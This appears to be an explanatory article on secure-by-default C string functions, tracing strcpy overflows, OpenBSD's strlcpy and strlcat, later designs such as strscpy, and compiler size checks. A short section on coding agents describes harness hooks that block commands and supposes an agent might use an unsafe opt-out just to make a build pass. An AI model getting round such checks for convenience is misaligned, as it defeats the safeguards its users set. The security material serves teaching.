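# Secure-by-default library functions, from strlcpy to code written by AI agents

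## How C strings overflow, and what a safe default is

A library function is secure by default if a programmer can call it in the most obvious way without opening a security hole. The idea has a long history in C, which Bell Labs developed in the early 1970s to build the Unix operating system (Ritchie, 1993, *The Development of the C Language*). C's standard library includes functions for copying and joining text that write past the end of their destination whenever the text is longer than the programmer expected. In the late 1990s the developers of OpenBSD, a free, security-focused Unix-like operating system, wrote the replacements strlcpy and strlcat, then changed their own code and build tools to steer programmers toward them. Google and the designers of the language Rust have applied the same thinking to database queries, web pages and memory access in general. The idea matters again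 now that AI programs write large amounts of code that nobody reads line by line.

### How C stores text

A C program stores text in a buffer, a fixed-size block of memory. The characters occupy consecutive bytes, and a byte with the value zero, the NUL terminator, marks the end. The word "cat" therefore takes four bytes. C does not store the length of the text, so a function that needs it starts at the first byte and counts until it reaches a zero byte.

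C also does not store a buffer's size with the buffer. Kern (2025) notes in *Safe Coding*, a report from Google's security engineers, that a C array carries no information about its bounds and is essentially just a pointer, the address of its first byte. A Rust vector, by contrast, holds a pointer and a length, and the code that fetches an element first checks the index against that length. In C, the function that declares a fixed-size array can get its size with `sizeof`, but passing the array to another function does not pass the size.

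This is the whole trouble with strcpy, the standard function for copying a string. Its declaration has room for two addresses and nothing else:

```
char *strcpy(char *dst, const char *src);
```

The function strcpy copies one byte from src to dst, moves both addresses on by one, and repeats until it has copied a zero, so only the source determines when it stops. The function strcat appends one string to another by finding the destination's terminator and copying from there in the same way. The function sprintf builds text from a template and a set of values, and writes as many bytes as those values need. None of these functions takes the size of the destination as an argument, so none can check whether the text will fit. If the destination is too small, "subsequent memory will be damaged" (OpenBSD Handbook, *strcpy(3)*, 2022).

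Miller and de Raadt (1999), in *strlcpy and strlcat*, the conference paper that presented the replacements, give a typical case. A program builds the path of a settings file in the user's home directory:

```
strcpy(path, homedir);
strcat(path, "/");
strcat(path, ".foorc");
```

homedir comes from the environment variable HOME, which the user can set to a string of any length. Suppose path has 12 bytes, another variable occupies the next four, and HOME is /home/al. In the diagram, \0 is the NUL terminator and a dash is a byte the program has not yet written.

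```
                   path (12 bytes)                      next variable
byte number        0  1  2  3  4  5  6  7  8  9 10 11 | 12 13 14 15
before             -  -  -  -  -  -  -  -  -  -  -  - |  D  A  T  A
after strcpy       /  h  o  m  e  /  a  l \0  -  -  - |  D  A  T  A
after "/"          /  h  o  m  e  /  a  l  / \0  -  - |  D  A  T  A
after ".foorc"     /  h  o  m  e  /  a  l  /  .  f  o |  o  r  c \0
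```

The finished string needs 16 bytes, and the last four are written into the neighboring variable. A write past the end of a buffer is called a buffer overflow, and it corrupts whatever is stored next to the buffer. The same three lines work correctly when the home directory's path is four characters long, so ordinary testing easily misses the fault. C does not require the program to stop after an overflow, so it may crash at once, crash much later, or continue with a wrong value.

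An attacker can exploit an overflow by choosing the bytes that spill over. When the buffer is a local variable, the memory beyond it usually includes the address where the processor will resume when the current function ends. An attacker who overwrites that address can make the processor run their own instructions with all the program's privileges.

The US cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI warn in the alert *Eliminating Buffer Overflow Vulnerabilities* (2025) that intruders frequently use buffer overflows to get into an organization's network and then move through it. The agencies call these flaws "unforgivable defects" because effective remedies have existed for decades. New cases still appear. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-120283* (2026), a threat database entry dated November 2, describes an overflow through strcpy in the web interface of a Linksys home router, with a severity score of 10 out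 of 10 and a public exploit. MITRE, a nonprofit that catalogs types of software flaws, ranks the unchecked copy 11th and the broader category of out-of-bounds writes fifth in its *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025).

### What the 1996 audit found

Theo de Raadt founded OpenBSD in 1995. In mid-1996, he, Todd Miller and other members of the project began reading its source code for security problems, starting with buffer overflows. OpenBSD describes a team of six to twelve people going through every critical component file by file. They looked for plain bugs and fixed them without first working out whether anyone could exploit them. During the most intense period, from late 1996 to mid-1997, they fixed thousands of security issues. The work also made the system more reliable. In *Re: Smashing the Stack: prevention?*, a message to the security mailing list Bugtraq, de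 Raadt (1997) mentions thousands of other bugs they fixed, including more than ten ways to crash the file-transfer server.

Many of the overflows came from strcpy, strcat and sprintf, or from hand-written loops with no length check. The more instructive mistakes were in code written by programmers who had tried to be careful. The usual advice at the time, repeated in the message de Raadt was replying to, was to replace strcpy and strcat with strncpy and strncat, older library functions that take a third argument limiting how many bytes they copy. Miller and de Raadt found "rampant misuse" of both replacements in the OpenBSD sources.

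The two functions treat the limit differently, both in unexpected ways. strncpy terminates its result only when the source is shorter than the limit, though programmers commonly believe it always does. If HOME is the 12-character string /home/albert, copying it into the 12-byte path with a limit of 12 fills the buffer and leaves no terminator. The copy itself does not overflow the buffer, but the next function that looks for the end of the string reads on into the neighboring variable and beyond. The safe procedure is to pass one less than the size of the buffer and then write the final zero by hand.

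With strncat the terminator is always there, and the limit is the trap. It must be the space still free in the destination, less one byte for the terminator, so the programmer has to write this:

```
strncat(path, ".foorc", sizeof(path) - strlen(path) - 1);
```

When path already holds the nine characters /home/al/, the right limit is 2. A programmer who passes sizeof(path), which is 12, causes the overflow in the diagram. If an earlier strncpy left path without a terminator, strlen also counts past the end of the buffer, and the subtraction should give a negative number. C does the subtraction in unsigned arithmetic, so the result wraps around to a huge positive number and the call effectively has no limit.

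Miller and de Raadt do not say how many misuses they found, and they grant that not all of them led to exploitable holes, so their description of misuse as "rampant" rests on their judgment as auditors. The functions' definitions do show how the misuses happen, and OpenBSD's own code had them too. Its developers converted a large amount of code to strncpy and strncat during the original audit, and in 1999 they were still finding bugs in that code.

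The functions also made the auditors' work harder. A call to strcpy is at least easy to spot, but a call to strncpy looks careful, and the auditor has to do the arithmetic to find out whether it is right. Some calls without the final hand-written zero were correct anyway, because the buffer happened to start out full of zeros. Miller and de Raadt concluded that they needed a foolproof alternative, partly to simplify the programmer's job and partly to make auditing easier. They wrote strlcpy and strlcat, which take the full size of the destination.

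Decades after the audit, programmers were still being advised to replace strcpy with strncpy. Version 4.16 of MITRE's *CWE-120*, the catalog entry for the unchecked copy, recommends it. MITRE rates the measure as only moderately effective, since programmers can still miscalculate the length, and warns elsewhere in the entry that strncpy may leave a string unterminated.

### Preconditions, defaults and opt-outs

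Kern uses the term "safety precondition" for a condition that must hold when an operation runs if the operation is to be safe. For strcpy, the precondition is that the source string and its terminator fit in the destination. C leaves it to the caller to ensure this, which can be hard in a large program because the code that determines the source's length may be in another module.

Preconditions also spread from a function to its callers. MITRE's entry shows a function that receives a string and copies it with strcpy into a local buffer of 24 bytes. Anyone who calls that function must keep the string under 24 characters, although this limit doesn't appear in its declaration. Kern similarly points out that a helper function that passes its argument straight into a database query is risky to call, and so is everything built on it.

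Checking more carefully by hand is unreliable, because the compiler can remove a check the programmer wrote. Kern gives a short C function that adds two non-negative numbers, checks that the sum is neither negative nor beyond the end of an array, and then reads the array at that position. A very large sum can overflow and come out negative, which the first check should catch. But the C standard doesn't define what a program does if such an addition overflows, so the compiler may proceed as if it never happens. The widely used compiler gcc, at its first level of optimization, removes the check as redundant, and the compiled program reads outside the array when the sum overflows.

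A bug class is the set of defects that share one cause, such as writing out of bounds or building a database query from untrusted text. Developers who think in classes respond to one bug by looking for others with the same cause. Williams (2000), in *OpenBSD plugs a rare security leak*, reports that when someone found a flaw involving malicious character strings in a chat program, OpenBSD's developers searched their entire source tree for the same kind of mistake. Such a search removes existing bugs but doesn't stop programmers from writing new ones of the same kind.

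Something is secure by default when the ordinary way of using it is safe and the unsafe way takes a deliberate, visible step. OpenBSD first used the phrase for its installed system, which comes with all non-essential services switched off. An administrator who wants a web server has to enable it, and is likely to learn about the risks while doing so. In code, the phrase means that a programmer who does the obvious thing gets a safe operation. An opt-out is a clearly marked way to leave the default. Rust, for example, allows direct access to raw memory only inside a block labeled "unsafe", so a reviewer can find every such place with a text search.

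Some defaults are much stronger than others. The weakest kind makes a mistake less likely. For example, a programmer who uses strlcpy will usually pass the right size because it is easy to write, but the compiler will still accept a wrong one.

A stronger default makes the mistake visible. A compiler can warn about every call to strcpy before the program runs. Java, Go and Rust check bounds while the program runs and raise an error where C would silently overwrite memory. As Kern observes, the caller can still violate the precondition with such a check in place, but the result is a defined failure instead of a vulnerability. That failure can still be harmful if it takes down a server or an embedded controller.

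The strongest kind prevents a program containing the mistake from compiling. It is the only kind that doesn't depend on the programmer understanding the problem or on someone later noticing a warning. Kern designed these methods for well-intentioned developers who make mistakes, and concedes that a determined programmer could get around them. In Google's experience, trusted developers are very unlikely to do so.

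### The same question for coding agents

A coding agent is a language model that reads and edits files, runs commands and tests its work in a loop until it finishes a programming task. The harness is the program that runs this loop and carries out the model's tool calls, which are requests for actions such as opening a file or running a command. A hook is a user's own program that the harness runs at a fixed point, such as before writing a file, and that can block the step.

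Anthropic, which makes the harness Claude Code, gives the example of a hook that checks shell commands before they run and blocks any that contain "rm -rf", which deletes a directory and everything in it. The harness then shows the model the reason. Another of Anthropic's examples blocks edits to sensitive files in the same way, so that the model can try a different approach. A user could write a hook that refuses any file containing strcpy, which for the agent would work more like a compiler error than a style rule.

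The argument for relying on safe defaults starts with how much work it takes to review code. In OpenBSD's audit, a team read the code file by file, often several times, and went back to files they had already cleared whenever someone discovered a new kind of flaw. That work grows with the amount of code. A default takes work to design and install, but it then applies to every later call, whether a person or an agent writes it. So the question is whether defaults can replace review when agents write more code than people read.

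The function strncpy was the recommended safe choice, but programmers who used it without understanding its rules wrote code that looked safer than it was. An agent could make the same mistake with any replacement that depends on correct use. It is also unclear whether an agent fits Kern's picture of the well-intentioned developer. An agent that isn't trying to do harm might still use an opt-out because it is the quickest way to get a build to pass, as a hurried programmer might. Researchers ran controlled experiments on the security of agents' code in 2025 and 2026, but none found so far gave agents safer C string functions and measured the result. Any conclusion about how agents would use strlcpy is therefore an extrapolation from other safeguards.

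## How strlcpy and strlcat work, and what they leave unsolved

The replacements take the same arguments as strcpy and strcat, plus one for the size of the destination. This is the declaration of strlcpy, and strlcat's differs only in the name:

```
size_t strlcpy(char *dst, const char *src, size_t dstsize);
```

size_t is C's unsigned integer type for sizes. In both functions, dstsize is the size of the whole destination buffer in bytes, including the byte for the NUL terminator. If the buffer is declared as an array in the calling function, the programmer can pass sizeof(dst) without calculating anything.

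### The rules and the return value

The function strlcpy copies at most dstsize - 1 characters and then writes the terminator. The function strlcat finds the end of the string already in the destination, appends at most dstsize - strlen(dst) - 1 characters, and terminates the result. It does the subtraction that programmers kept getting wrong with strncat. According to OpenBSD's manual page *strlcpy, strlcat*, the terminator is missing only if dstsize is zero, which leaves no room for it, or if strlcat is called on a destination whose string is already longer than dstsize, which means that the size is wrong or the buffer doesn't hold a proper string. Neither function changes the bytes after the terminator, whereas strncpy fills them all with zeros.

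Both functions return the length the complete string would have, not counting the terminator. This is the length of the source for strlcpy, and the original length of the destination plus the length of the source for strlcat. If the return value is greater than or equal to dstsize, the function has truncated the string.

Miller and de Raadt first planned to keep the rules of strncpy and strncat and only add guaranteed termination. They made the size argument the full size of the buffer because they had seen strncat misused. At first the functions returned the number of characters copied, which they already had when they finished, but a caller couldn't use that number to detect truncation. With an 8-byte buffer, strlcpy would return 7 for a source of seven characters, which fits exactly, and also for sources of 8 or 800 characters, which don't fit. Miller and de Raadt chose instead to return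 the length of the full string, before any truncation. The three calls then return 7, 8 and 800, so the caller can detect the truncation and knows to allocate 801 bytes if it needs all of the longest string.

They took the rule from snprintf, the version of sprintf with a size limit. Apart from the return type and some restrictions on where a program may safely call snprintf, these two lines are equivalent:

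```
n = strlcpy(dst, src, len);
n = snprintf(dst, len, "%s", src);
```

### One copy, byte by byte

The path /home/al has eight characters, so it needs nine bytes. The diagram shows what happens when a program copies it into an 8-byte buffer with each of three functions, passing 8 to any function that takes a limit.

```
                  dst (8 bytes)            next variable
byte number       0  1  2  3  4  5  6  7 |  8  9 10 11
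before            -  -  -  -  -  -  -  - |  D  A  T  A
strcpy            /  h  o  m  e  /  a  l | \0  A  T  A
strncpy           /  h  o  m  e  /  a  l |  D  A  T  A
strlcpy           /  h  o  m  e  /  a \0 |  D  A  T  A
```

strcpy writes nine bytes, and the terminator lands on the first byte of the next variable. strncpy writes exactly eight and leaves no terminator, so the string now runs on as /home/alDATA. strlcpy writes seven characters and a terminator, and returns 8.

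Only strlcpy both produces a valid string and leaves the neighboring memory intact. But the string is now /home/a, the path to a different directory, which on a shared machine may belong to another user. If the program ignores the return value of 8 and carries on, it may read settings that this other user has planted, or save al's private files where the other user can read them. Either would be a security bug, even though no memory was corrupted. *Truncating Strings while Copying*, part of the GNU C Library manual, similarly warns that a shortened user name can identify the wrong user. It adds that a cut can fall in the middle of a character that takes several bytes, leaving invalid text.

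### Four versions of the settings path

Miller and de Raadt's paper presents four versions of the settings-file example. The first is the strcpy and strcat code that overflowed the 12-byte buffer, plus a line that measures the finished string. The second uses strncpy and strncat correctly. It passes sizeof(path) - 1 to strncpy, explicitly writes a zero into the last byte, and recalculates the free space before each strncat. It never writes outside path, but it depends on four separate subtractions of one, each of which a reviewer has to check.

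The third version is a direct conversion to the new functions. The comments show what each line does when HOME is /home/al and path has 12 bytes:

```
strlcpy(path, homedir, sizeof(path));     /* path: /home/al       returns 8  */
strlcat(path, "/", sizeof(path));         /* path: /home/al/      returns 9  */
strlcat(path, ".foorc", sizeof(path));    /* path: /home/al/.f    returns 15 */
len = strlen(path);                       /* len: 11 */
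```

This version is as easy to read as the original, but the last strlcat had room for only two more characters, so the program now has the name of a file called .f. The final strlen returns 11 without indicating an error. The second version produces the same wrong name, but the programmer can't easily detect the truncation there because strncpy and strncat return only the address of the destination.

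The fourth version checks each return value before continuing. These lines are for the last call, and the first two have the same check. ENAMETOOLONG is the standard Unix error code for a name that is too long.

```
len = strlcat(path, ".foorc", sizeof(path));    /* returns 15 */
if (len >= sizeof(path))                        /* path has 12 bytes */
        return (ENAMETOOLONG);
```

The program now reports an error instead of using the wrong name. It also no longer needs the final strlen, because a successful last call has already returned the length. This nine-line version is the only one of the four that is safe in both respects.

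### Speed

Programmers in the 1990s might have resisted a safer function if it had been slower. Miller and de Raadt wrote a test program that copied the 19-character string "this is just a test" 1,000 times into a 1,024-byte buffer, and ran it on a 25 MHz Motorola 68040 and a 166 MHz Alpha.

| Function | 68040 (seconds) | Alpha (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| strcpy | 0.137 | 0.018 |
| strncpy | 0.464 | 0.10 |
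| strlcpy | 0.14 | 0.02 |

strlcpy cost almost nothing over strcpy, while strncpy took more than three times as long on the first machine and five times as long on the second. They had built the test as a worst case for strncpy, and they concede that it is somewhat unfair. For each copy strncpy writes about a thousand zeros after the text, and they suspect that this stream of zeros also pushes useful data out of the processor's cache. They defend the choice on the ground that real programs often look like this, since a buffer for a path name was 1,024 bytes long and most file names are much shorter. The maintainers of ncurses, a library for text-based screens, had recently removed one strncpy and made one of their tools four times faster.

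The paper has no timings for the reverse case, a long source and a small buffer. strlcpy would be at a disadvantage there because it has to read to the end of the source to compute the length it returns. According to the GNU manual, strlcpy's running time grows with the length of the source even when the size argument is small.

### What can still go wrong

C lets callers ignore a return value, and the manual page's first example does so, using an explicit "(void)" to show that the omission is deliberate. According to the same page, callers are responsible for handling truncation. How often they fail to do so is hard to establish. *Strlcpy and strlcat*, part of isopenbsdsecu.re's critical review of OpenBSD's security measures, reports that OpenBSD's own source does not check the return value consistently, but the finding comes from what the reviewer calls a quick glance.

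Paul Eggert, a developer of GNU software, looked at OpenSSH, the remote-login program that OpenBSD's developers maintain, soon after it switched to the new functions. In a 2012 message, *Re: If glibc had a logo what would it be?*, he reported that nearly every use was unnecessary, because the program would have behaved the same with strcpy and strcat. The exception was a bug that silent truncation had caused. In 2014, he wrote more cautiously on the glibc mailing list that the calls he examined had fixed no bugs and "may have introduced one". He described both the survey and the number of calls as small. Also, the size limit has no effect in correct code and exists to contain the damage when a programmer gets a length wrong, so his first finding is weaker evidence against strlcpy than it seems.

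A wrong size argument brings the original problem back. There are several easy ways to pass one:

```
strlcpy(dst, src, sizeof(src));
strlcpy(dst, src, strlen(src) + 1);
strlcpy(p, src, sizeof(p));
```

The first call passes the size of the wrong array and can overflow dst if src is larger. The second sets the limit to whatever the source needs, so it overflows exactly when strcpy would. In the third, p is a pointer passed in by the function's caller, so sizeof(p) is the size of an address, 8 bytes on a 64-bit machine. That call truncates long strings even when the buffer has room for them, and it can overflow a buffer smaller than 8 bytes. Eggert (2012), in *Re: FAQ about strlcpy/strlcat ?*, calls the extra argument one more thing to program and to get wrong. Compilers can catch some of these mistakes when they know the size of the buffer.

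The manual page itself contains a warning about this kind of error. Each strlcat has to walk through the destination to find its end, and a programmer who has kept the length from the previous call can skip the walk:

```
used = strlcpy(path, dir, sizeof(path));
if (used >= sizeof(path))
        return (ENAMETOOLONG);
left = sizeof(path) - used;
if (strlcpy(path + used, file, left) >= left)
        return (ENAMETOOLONG);
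```

The second copy starts where the first string ends, so its size argument must be the remaining space, which the programmer must again calculate by hand. The first check is now essential too. Without it, a long `dir` can make `used` larger than the buffer, so the second copy starts outside the buffer and the subtraction wraps around to an enormous size. OpenBSD's developers question such optimizations because they defeat the purpose of the functions, and admit that "the first version of this manual page got it wrong."

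strlcpy also reads the source until it meets a zero byte, however small dstsize is. If the source has no terminator, perhaps because an earlier strncpy left it off, the function reads on into other memory and may crash the program. In *strlcpy() notes* (2022), Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux kernel, argues that this flaw is fatal because the alleged main reason to use strlcpy is to handle untrusted strings, and it cannot do so safely. The kernel's version could also return a length that didn't match the text in the buffer if another part of the system changed the source during the call.

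This objection matters more in a kernel, which handles memory that other programs can write to, than in most ordinary programs. strcpy also keeps reading when the source is unterminated, so replacing it with strlcpy doesn't make the problem worse. Replacing strncpy does, because strncpy never reads more bytes than its limit, while strlcpy has to read the whole source to return its full length. In *Comments on "Ushering out strlcpy()"*, on the Linux news site LWN, one reader suggested capping the read in strlcpy as well. Another answered that this would break programs that use the returned length to allocate a large enough buffer in one step.

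Replacing strncpy can also cause damage because some code relies on its zero padding. The Linux kernel's cryptography code filled in fixed-size records with space for several names and passed them to ordinary programs. A developer changed some of its strncpy calls to strlcpy. The names were still correct, but the bytes after each terminator now held whatever had been in that memory before, and the kernel passed those on too. NVD's *CVE-2018-19854 Detail*, the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes a potential leak of sensitive memory. Biggers (2018), in *[PATCH] crypto*, fixed the problem by changing the calls back to strncpy.

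Eric Biggers, an engineer at Google, then found that two other people had proposed the same replacement elsewhere in that code, which would have caused more leaks. "Apparently no one can get this right with the current approach", he wrote in a follow-up change, *crypto*. He rewrote the reporting functions to zero the entire structure before copying anything. Miller and de Raadt had warned in 1999 that their functions could not replace strncpy everywhere, because some fixed-size records don't hold true C strings. A developer needs to know which kind of buffer each call fills before swapping the names.

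### The critics and the defenders

In August 2000 Christoph Hellwig proposed adding strlcpy and strlcat to glibc, the GNU C library that most Linux systems use. Ulrich Drepper, glibc's maintainer, refused within hours, and the dispute over adoption lasted more than two decades. Drepper (2000), in *Re: PATCH: safe string copy and concetation*, called the functions "horribly inefficient BSD crap", referring to the family of Unix systems that includes OpenBSD. He argued that a correct program always knows how long its strings are and can therefore copy them with memcpy, which copies a given number of bytes without looking for a terminator.

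When Hellwig objected that memcpy doesn't terminate strings, Drepper gave him this line:

```
*((char *) mempcpy (dst, src, n)) = '\0';
```

mempcpy is a GNU function that copies n bytes and returns the address just after the last one, which is where the line writes the zero. When a program joins several pieces, it can continue from that address each time and write a single terminator at the end. strlcat, by contrast, has to search for the end of the string at every call.

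Drepper also argued that strlcpy hides bugs. If a string is too long for its buffer, he said, the program must allocate more memory or signal an error rather than just cut the string short. The GNU manual still recommends allocating memory to fit the string, and warns that truncation can mask faults that automatic checks would otherwise catch. A tool that stops the program at a buffer overflow won't catch the bug if strlcpy has truncated the string, because no overflow occurs.

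The /home/a example supports the argument about hidden errors, but the mempcpy line is a weaker answer because it contains no check. With /home/al and an 8-byte buffer, n is 8, and the line writes nine bytes, just as strcpy does. It is safe only if the programmer has already compared n with the size of the buffer. *STR03-C. Do not inadvertently truncate a string*, a rule from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, puts that comparison into the code. The code measures the source, reports an error if it doesn't fit, and otherwise calls strcpy. This works only if the programmer remembers the test every time.

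David A. Wheeler, who writes about secure programming, disputed that the truncation is silent. In LWN's *Comments on "Adding strlcpy() to glibc"*, he pointed out that the functions report it in their return value, and that many other C functions also require the caller to check for an error. A caller who ignores strlcpy's result gets a truncated string, whereas strcpy overflows the buffer without reporting it. A message from Eggert to the glibc list quotes Wheeler's reply that telling programmers to just write correct code had been failing for more than four decades.

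A reader called quotemstr gave Wheeler a better answer than Drepper's, arguing that strlcpy mixes up two situations. In the first, the programmer is sure that the string fits, so an overlong string is a bug and the program should stop. In the second, overlong strings are expected, for instance because users type them, and the program needs a way to handle them. The reader preferred the functions of Annex K, an optional part of the C standard, which call an error handler when a string is too long. Wheeler had pressed for those too, but many glibc developers had rejected them.

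There was also a complaint about the amount of code. A member of the working group for POSIX, the standard for Unix-like systems, recalls in msbrown (2012), in *The ups and downs of strlcpy()*, that glibc participants had made this point: correct use of the functions typically took more lines than writing the operation from scratch. The nine-line version of the settings path seems to bear them out, since snprintf can build the same path in one call with one check:

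```
n = snprintf(path, sizeof(path), "%s/.foorc", homedir);
if (n < 0 || (size_t)n >= sizeof(path))
        return (ENAMETOOLONG);
```

However, the strlcpy version doesn't need all three of its checks. Once one call has truncated the string, the buffer is full, and any later strlcat that tries to add at least one character returns at least dstsize. A single check after the last call would therefore catch any truncation here. snprintf also reads the whole source and truncates the same way, so, as Wheeler argued on the glibc mailing list, anyone who rejects strlcpy for these faults should reject snprintf too.

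OpenBSD's fullest reply is a conference slide, *Compare to strlcpy / strlcat*, which gives ease of auditing and repairing code as the main criterion for the functions. The slide concedes that new critical code will use other techniques, but argues that nobody will fix old code without a clear and simple improvement. To turn strcpy(path, homedir) into strlcpy(path, homedir, sizeof(path)), an auditor edits one line and needs to check only the declaration of path. To follow Drepper's advice, the auditor has to trace lengths through the program or introduce allocated memory that something must later free. Drepper was describing how to write a program well, while OpenBSD had thousands of files that other people had already written. OpenBSD has the better case for repairing those files, as long as the auditor also decides what should happen when the string is too long.

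### strscpy and later designs

Chris Metcalf designed a Linux kernel string function that makes truncation harder to miss. In *tile gxio*, an earlier change to code for Tile processors, he criticized strlcpy because the caller has to repeat the buffer size to test the result. He replaced it there with a function that copies nothing if the string doesn't fit, which in his words makes it "mandatory for callers to test the error code."

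In April 2015 Metcalf proposed a general version, strscpy, in *[PATCH 2/3] string*. It returned the number of characters copied, or the negative error code -E2BIG if the string was too long, so the caller only had to check whether the result was negative. In that proposal, a failed copy also left an empty string in the destination, so that nobody would mistake a truncated string for the complete one. This made the default safe, and a programmer who wanted the truncated string had to opt out by calling a clearly named second function, strscpy_truncate.

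The kernel adopted a milder form, *strscpy*. According to the kernel's documentation, the function copies as much as fits, terminates the result, and signals truncation only through an error code. A caller who ignores that code is left with /home/a, just as with strlcpy. Linux man-pages' *strscpy* (2026) remarks that "safety is a relative term" and suggests that a better name would mention truncation.

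The new function solves the problem of the unterminated source because it never reads more bytes than its size argument specifies. But it isn't a drop-in replacement for strlcpy. Cook (2020), in *[PATCH] docs*, a change to the kernel's list of deprecated functions, tells developers to take care wherever code uses strlcpy's return value. For example, if code adds the result to a running position, a truncation would move that position backward.

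strscpy is also less forgiving of a wrong size. For speed it copies several bytes at a time, and it may write zeros anywhere up to the stated limit. Torvalds gives the example of a 5-byte buffer, the string "hi" and a size argument of 8. On a typical 64-bit PC the function writes all eight bytes, three of them outside the buffer, although the string needs only three. With the same mistaken argument strlcpy would write three bytes and do no harm. Torvalds calls strscpy "kind of broken too", and thinks that a general-purpose function should take separate sizes for the source and the destination.

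The developers of curl, a widely used data transfer program, did something close to that in 2025. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, describes their function curlx_strcopy in *no strcpy either* (2025). It takes the size of the destination and the length of the source, and calls memcpy only if the string and its terminator fit. This is Drepper's method with the missing check built in. If the string is too long, a debugging build stops at once, and any other build sets the destination to an empty string. The function returns nothing, and a reader of the blog objected that it should report failure. Stenberg admits that it is more cumbersome than strcpy, and proposes checking in a decade how it has worked out.

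The table shows how these designs treat the path /home/al and an 8-byte buffer.

| Function | Destination afterwards | Return value | Reads from the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| strncpy | /home/al, no terminator | address of the buffer | at most 8 bytes |
| strlcpy | /home/a | 8 | the whole string |
| strscpy, as Metcalf proposed it | empty string | -E2BIG | at most 8 bytes |
| strscpy, as the kernel adopted it | /home/a | -E2BIG | at most 8 bytes |
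| curlx_strcopy | empty string | none | nothing, since the string is too long |

The caller supplies the 8 in every row. If the buffer had only six bytes, each of the first four functions would write past its end, and curlx_strcopy would do the same with any string of six or seven characters.

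## How a compiler can check buffer sizes

A compiler can often detect a wrong size argument because the array that the call fills may be declared a few lines earlier in the same file. Anil Madhavapeddy added such a check to OpenBSD's copy of gcc in June 2003, and it first shipped in OpenBSD 3.4, according to isopenbsdsecu.re's *Compiler-powered hardening*. The -Wbounded warning option controls this static check, which examines the source code without running the program.

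### Marking the buffer and its size

To a compiler, the declaration of strlcpy lists two addresses and a number, and nothing in it connects the number with the first address. Madhavapeddy supplied the connection with an annotation after the declaration:

```
size_t strlcpy(char *dst, const char *src, size_t dstsize)
        __attribute__((__bounded__(__string__, 1, 3)));
```

In the annotation for strlcpy, the word "string" selects a style of checking, and the numbers identify argument 1 as the buffer and argument 3 as its size. At each call to strlcpy, the compiler prints a warning if the buffer is an array of fixed length and the size is a constant larger than that length. The annotations are in the system's header files, the shared declarations that programs include, so a program gets the check without changing its own code.

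OpenBSD's *gcc-local*, the manual page for the project's changes to gcc, describes five styles:

| Style | What the numbers give | Example |
|---|---|---|
| buffer | the buffer and its length in bytes | memcpy: `__buffer__, 1, 3` |
| string | the same, with an extra test for a size taken from a pointer | strlcpy: `__string__, 1, 3` |
| wcstring | the buffer and its length in wide characters, which can take several bytes each | wcslcpy: `__wcstring__, 1, 3` |
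| size | the buffer, the number of elements and the size of each | fread: `__size__, 1, 3, 2` |
| minbytes | the buffer and the fewest bytes it may have | ctime_r: `__minbytes__, 2, 26` |

In the size style, the compiler multiplies the number of elements by the size of each. A call to fread that reads 100 records of 12 bytes needs 1,200 bytes, so the compiler warns if the array has only 1,000. ctime_r, which writes a date as text, takes no size argument, so its annotation gives a fixed minimum of 26 bytes for the second argument.

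Combined with the option -Wformat, the check also covers sscanf, a function that extracts values from text according to a template. There the limit is part of the template and does not include the terminator:

```
char name[10];
sscanf(line, "%10s", name);     /* can write 11 bytes; "%9s" is right */
```

### A size taken from a pointer

OpenBSD's conference slides from 2007 include a "spot the bug" exercise with this call:

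```
strlcpy(test, string, sizeof(string));
```

The destination, test, is an array, but string is a pointer to the text, so on a 64-bit machine the limit is 8 and test holds "Hey Wor" after the copy. On a 32-bit machine it would hold "Hey". The mistake is easy to make when converting strcpy(test, string), because the programmer has to add a third argument and could take the size of either variable.

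The usual return-value check may not reveal it either. If test is big enough for the whole text, the returned length is less than sizeof(test), and the copy appears to have succeeded.

A plain comparison of sizes also misses this bug, because 8 is smaller than the array, so the string style has its extra test, which warns if the size came from sizeof on a pointer. Programmers rarely want the size of an address as the limit for a string.

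### What the check found

In January 2005, Madhavapeddy offered the check to the developers of DragonFly BSD, a related system. In his message, quoted by Dillon (2005) in *strcpy -> strlcpy?*, he recalled that the check had caught about 10 bugs that OpenBSD's developers introduced while converting their own source tree to the new functions. Comparing sizes with fixed arrays had turned up another 60 to 70, mainly in ports, the third-party programs that OpenBSD adapts to its system. Many of those were sscanf limits that were one too high. OpenBSD's 2007 slides report hundreds of bugs found in ports.

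These are recollections and running counts rather than results from a study. They don't include how many calls were examined or how many wrong sizes were missed, so they can't show how much of the problem the check removes. The 10 bugs in OpenBSD's own conversions are still revealing, because the people doing the conversions were replacing unsafe calls and knew what to look for.

Matthew Dillon, who leads DragonFly BSD, turned down the offer. He had seen the pointer mistake only once or twice in the FreeBSD and DragonFly code he had read, too rarely to "justify maintaining a compiler hack for it". He thought a separate analysis tool would be better. Madhavapeddy largely agreed, and wouldn't have bothered with the check for a project that wasn't planning a mass conversion.

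According to the manual page, the check's main limit is that it works only when the array has a fixed size and the size argument is a constant. If a program allocates the buffer while running, or a function receives it from its caller, the compiler gives no warning. A missing warning can therefore mean either that the size is right or that the compiler could not check it.

### How OpenBSD lost the check

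As of 2005, Madhavapeddy had not submitted the check to gcc's developers. It existed only in OpenBSD's copy of gcc, so someone had to carry it over whenever the project changed compilers.

OpenBSD had trouble moving its buffer-size check, -Wbounded, to a new version of gcc. Its commit messages, preserved in a code browser run by DragonFly BSD, show that the project imported gcc 4.2.1 in October 2009. The following May, a developer made the new compiler accept -Wbounded but ignore it, as a stopgap. The check returned in September 2011 without the pointer test, which had become "very difficult to implement for gcc4", though OpenBSD's manual page still describes that test. In January 2014 the developers turned the warning on by default, and the commit message quotes de Raadt on the need for "at least one unforgiving platform in the ecosystem."

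According to a bug report, LLVM's *Clang errors out on OpenBSD's bounded attribute* (2013), the LLVM project's C compiler, clang, at first ignored the annotation and then began to reject it as an error. Almost nothing would compile on OpenBSD as a result, because the annotations are in widely used headers. The reporter expected that someone would eventually add real support. Ballman (2013), in *Fix Clang support for OpenBSD 'bounded' attribute*, instead made clang skip the annotation properly. Clang still treated the annotation this way in 2017, when OpenBSD switched its main platforms, i386 and amd64, to clang.

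Clang still ignores the "bounded" attribute. LLVM's attribute definitions put it in a category that clang will "parse but discard with no checking", and LLVM's test for it only checks that clang accepts it. OpenBSD did not add the check to clang either. Its list of changes to clang, *clang-local*, includes a new warning about a dangerous printf feature but not -Wbounded.

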